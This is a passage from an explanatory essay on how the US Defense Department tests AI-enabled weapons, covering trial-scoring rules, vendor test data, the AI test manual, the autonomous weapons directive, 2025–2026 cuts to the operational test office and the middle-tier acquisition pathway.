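| Count every trial | 20 | 200 | 10.0% | Fails |
| Discard only the failed trials with link problems | 8 | 188 | 4.3% | Passes |
| Discard every trial with link problems | 8 | 140 | 5.7% | Fails |

Honest testers can make this mistake because they investigate failures more closely than successes. They can avoid it by writing the rule for which trials are valid before the test and applying it without seeing whether the software succeeded. They should also report the result with all trials included, so that the command can see how much excluding trials changed it.

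A rule for discarding trials is almost certainly a criterion for performance assessment, so the vendor cannot help write it. Testers may still need the vendor's logs to work out why the software failed, and they can ask for them as long as they decide for themselves whether to discard the trial. The Department of Defense requires a formal scoring process, but the program manager's working group develops it, so people who want the program to succeed may still influence how trials are scored.

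Vendors' own test data can also affect whether a system passes. Under the same instruction, operational testers are to make as much use as possible of relevant tests by contractors and developers. This saves money, but combining the results can hide a failure in the operational test. Suppose the vehicle finder has to find 85 percent of vehicles, and it finds 900 of 1,000 in the vendor's tests but only 70 of 100 in the operational test. The combined result is 970 of 1,100, or 88 percent, so the software passes even though it missed 30 percent of vehicles on realistic missions.

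The instruction guards against this by having the test agency decide whether earlier data are suitable and review data that later software changes may have made obsolete. Testers should also report the operational result separately. A gap as large as the one between 90 percent and 70 percent is a strong sign that the vendor's tests left out something important.

### Testing policy for AI

According to the Department of Defense test office's manual on AI, the test dataset hidden from developers should use existing scenarios, such as those for defense planning. This is a useful protection because officials usually wrote those scenarios before the product existed and had no reason to fit them to it. The dataset must share no items with the training data, should include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and should grow over time.

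The program manager appoints a "trusted agent" to help the testers identify and maintain the test data, which gives that person a lot of influence over the result. A vendor employee in this role would necessarily help set criteria for data collection. A program office employee could do the job, but testers would need to check the data selection themselves.

The manual also suggests measuring how similar the test data are to the training data and to real missions. If most of the test video closely resembles the training video, a high score shows mainly that the model can repeat what it has learned. Test plans must state when and how often the model is trained, including during the test. Otherwise, testers could average the results of two different models and report a score that neither achieved.

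Testers must also evaluate the people using the system, including whether they can predict what it will do and notice when it behaves strangely. For the vehicle finder, testers could secretly feed the software video from a misaligned camera and see how long analysts keep trusting its marks, which a vendor's benchmark of labeled video would not measure.

Because the manual doesn't cover generative AI, operational testers of a language model have only the department's general instruction to follow. They may turn to outside benchmark writers for help, but the statute should bar any writer that helped develop the model for the department from helping to set the operational criteria.

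### The autonomous weapons directive

A weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action must also comply with the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023). The directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing, a design that lets people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and senior-level review of many such weapons before development and again before fielding. It doesn't set pass marks, so each program still needs its own measurable criteria. The department's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends methods that could supply some of these criteria, such as adversarial testing and certifying a system for one task at a time.

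The vehicle finder falls outside the directive because it only marks vehicles for an analyst. This could change if officials adopted a broader definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. Under that definition, the software that finds the target would be part of the weapon, and its recall would matter to the weapon's review.

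In a memorandum on June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum also ordered a review of purchasing procedures within 120 days (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Annual reviews are reasonable for a policy on such fast-changing technology. But in a June letter to Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or weakened human judgment (Gallego, 2026).

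The deadline passed in early September. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published an updated directive, so the 2023 version is the latest public version.

### What the test office can do

Congress created the test office after weapons failed in use or in testing. Senator Warren's office cites the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The Senate approved the office 91 to 5. According to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), Army officials were later accused of misleading Congress about the Bradley armored vehicle, and in 1986 lawmakers put the office in charge of live-fire tests as well.

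For a major program, the director approves the test plan, including its funding, and decides how many new weapons the service must buy for testing. After the test, the director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. Congress receives the same report as the Secretary of Defense, who can add comments but not change it. The program can't go beyond limited early production until the report arrives.

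However, the law does not require the report to be favorable. The department can buy a weapon that the director considers ineffective, and it can field a weapon before the report is finished. The office's influence therefore depends on leaders and lawmakers acting on its findings.

### The cuts since May 2025

Hegseth ordered the test office's civilian staff cut to 30 on May 27, 2025, when about 106 of its 126 authorized civilian posts were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Military Times (2026) reports that the order also ended contractor support within seven days and left the office with one senior executive. Two directorates closed, including one that handled emerging technologies.

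The office recovered slightly, to 45 authorized posts by September 2025. GAO found in its June 2026 review that the recovery was uneven. Cyber assessment had nine posts in January 2026, down from ten before the cuts. Land warfare had five, down from 19, and air warfare, which would probably oversee the vehicle finder, had six, down from 14.

The number of programs on the oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The list had held between 237 and 266 programs in the four years before that. Staff shortages don't explain every removal, because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee others. Authorized staff fell by a larger share than the list did, so the office went from about two programs per authorized post to nearly four.

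The staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had received more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost some of the secure workspace they needed for classified work. GAO concluded that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were now more likely to reach troops, but it did not identify any that already had.

For AI, the loss of expertise may be worse than the loss of time. An aircraft specialist can see that a test plan has too few flights, but may not notice that most of the test video comes from the same place as the training video. The office could then approve a seriously flawed plan, and its approval would make the result look more reliable than it is.

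### The argument over the cuts

Hegseth's order said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that troops may be safer with a new weapon that has some unknown faults than with an old one while the new one is still being tested.

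That can be true, particularly in a war. Some of the work also looks redundant, because the service's test agency and the test office both analyze the same results. But a service's leaders are most likely to be annoyed by a second analysis when it is most useful, which is when they are pressing their own testers for a good result.

The department gave efficiency as its reason. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the decision was at least partly a response to the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's missile defense project.

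Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". A former official from the first Trump administration warned that the office couldn't perform its legal duties with only "a couple of handfuls of people". Congress responded in the fiscal 2026 defense act by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. Senators also asked the nominee for director how to protect the office's independence but got no clear answer at the hearing, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*.

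In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent Hegseth 26 questions. One asked whether the services or defense industry representatives had helped choose which programs the test office dropped from its list. This matters because a company that can't legally help set the criteria for an operational test would benefit even more if the office stopped reviewing its program. The letter gave no evidence that any company had helped choose the programs.

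Warren and Norcross also objected that the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. The department called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that published its own copies, said the files were still on the site as of August 17, but without links to them. If the files disappear, a program office buying AI will find it harder to learn which problems earlier tests missed.

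Testing can improve without becoming slower. In a December 2025 report, GAO criticized the department's policies for lagging behind leading companies, which test quickly and repeatedly during development. For AI that changes every few weeks, one large test at the end may come too late to influence the design. GAO's recommendations could therefore serve Hegseth's goal of faster delivery. But Warren and Norcross wrote that the department had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations by August, and the test office now has fewer people to join programs early.

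### The middle-tier pathway

The department can also avoid much of this oversight by buying a weapon through the "middle tier of acquisition". Congress created this pathway in 2015 for projects that can produce a working prototype or field a proven product within about five years. It suits AI fairly well, since software can change several times before a traditional program completes its required documentation.

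Under the law, middle-tier projects are not major programs, however much they cost, so the test office has no automatic duty to approve their operational test plans. The office's director can add them to the oversight list. As of February 2026, however, the list included only 15 of the roughly 110 middle-tier projects, even though Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this kind of oversight.

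Suppose the Air Force develops a $5 billion drone with a built-in vehicle finder. As a major program, the drone would need a director-approved test plan, a full operational test and a report to Congress before large-scale production. On the middle tier, the Air Force would plan an "operational demonstration" instead. If the drone weren't on the oversight list, the Air Force's own test agency would approve the plan, and Congress might never receive an independent report.

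Department of Defense policy includes some safeguards. A middle-tier project needs a test strategy before it formally begins, which is earlier than many programs have one. Testers must plan the demonstration as if it were a full initial operational test if the drone is going straight into regular use, but the demonstration can be more preliminary if the drone is going to another pathway first. The policy generally doesn't provide for follow-on operational tests while a project is on the middle tier, which is a weakness for AI because the model may change soon after the demonstration.

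Staff at the test office told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire testing. Their concern is about incentives and doesn't prove that a service has done this. The figure of 15 in 110 doesn't prove it either, because many of the other projects may be small or low-risk. A service may also choose the pathway only because it is faster, and lose the outside review as a side effect.

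The rule against contractors setting criteria probably still applies to the demonstration, because department policy counts it as an operational test. But no outsider is checking for breaches of that rule, or for test plans that follow it and still leave out forests. GAO has asked Congress to consider explicitly requiring the test office to oversee middle-tier projects. The office would also need more staff, since 95 more projects would increase its current list by more than half.

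Until then, a service that wants an independent opinion can ask another service for one. The Air Force could have the Army's or Navy's test agency review the drone's test plan and rescore a sample of the trials. Those testers would still work for the department, but their own service wouldn't be buying the drone.
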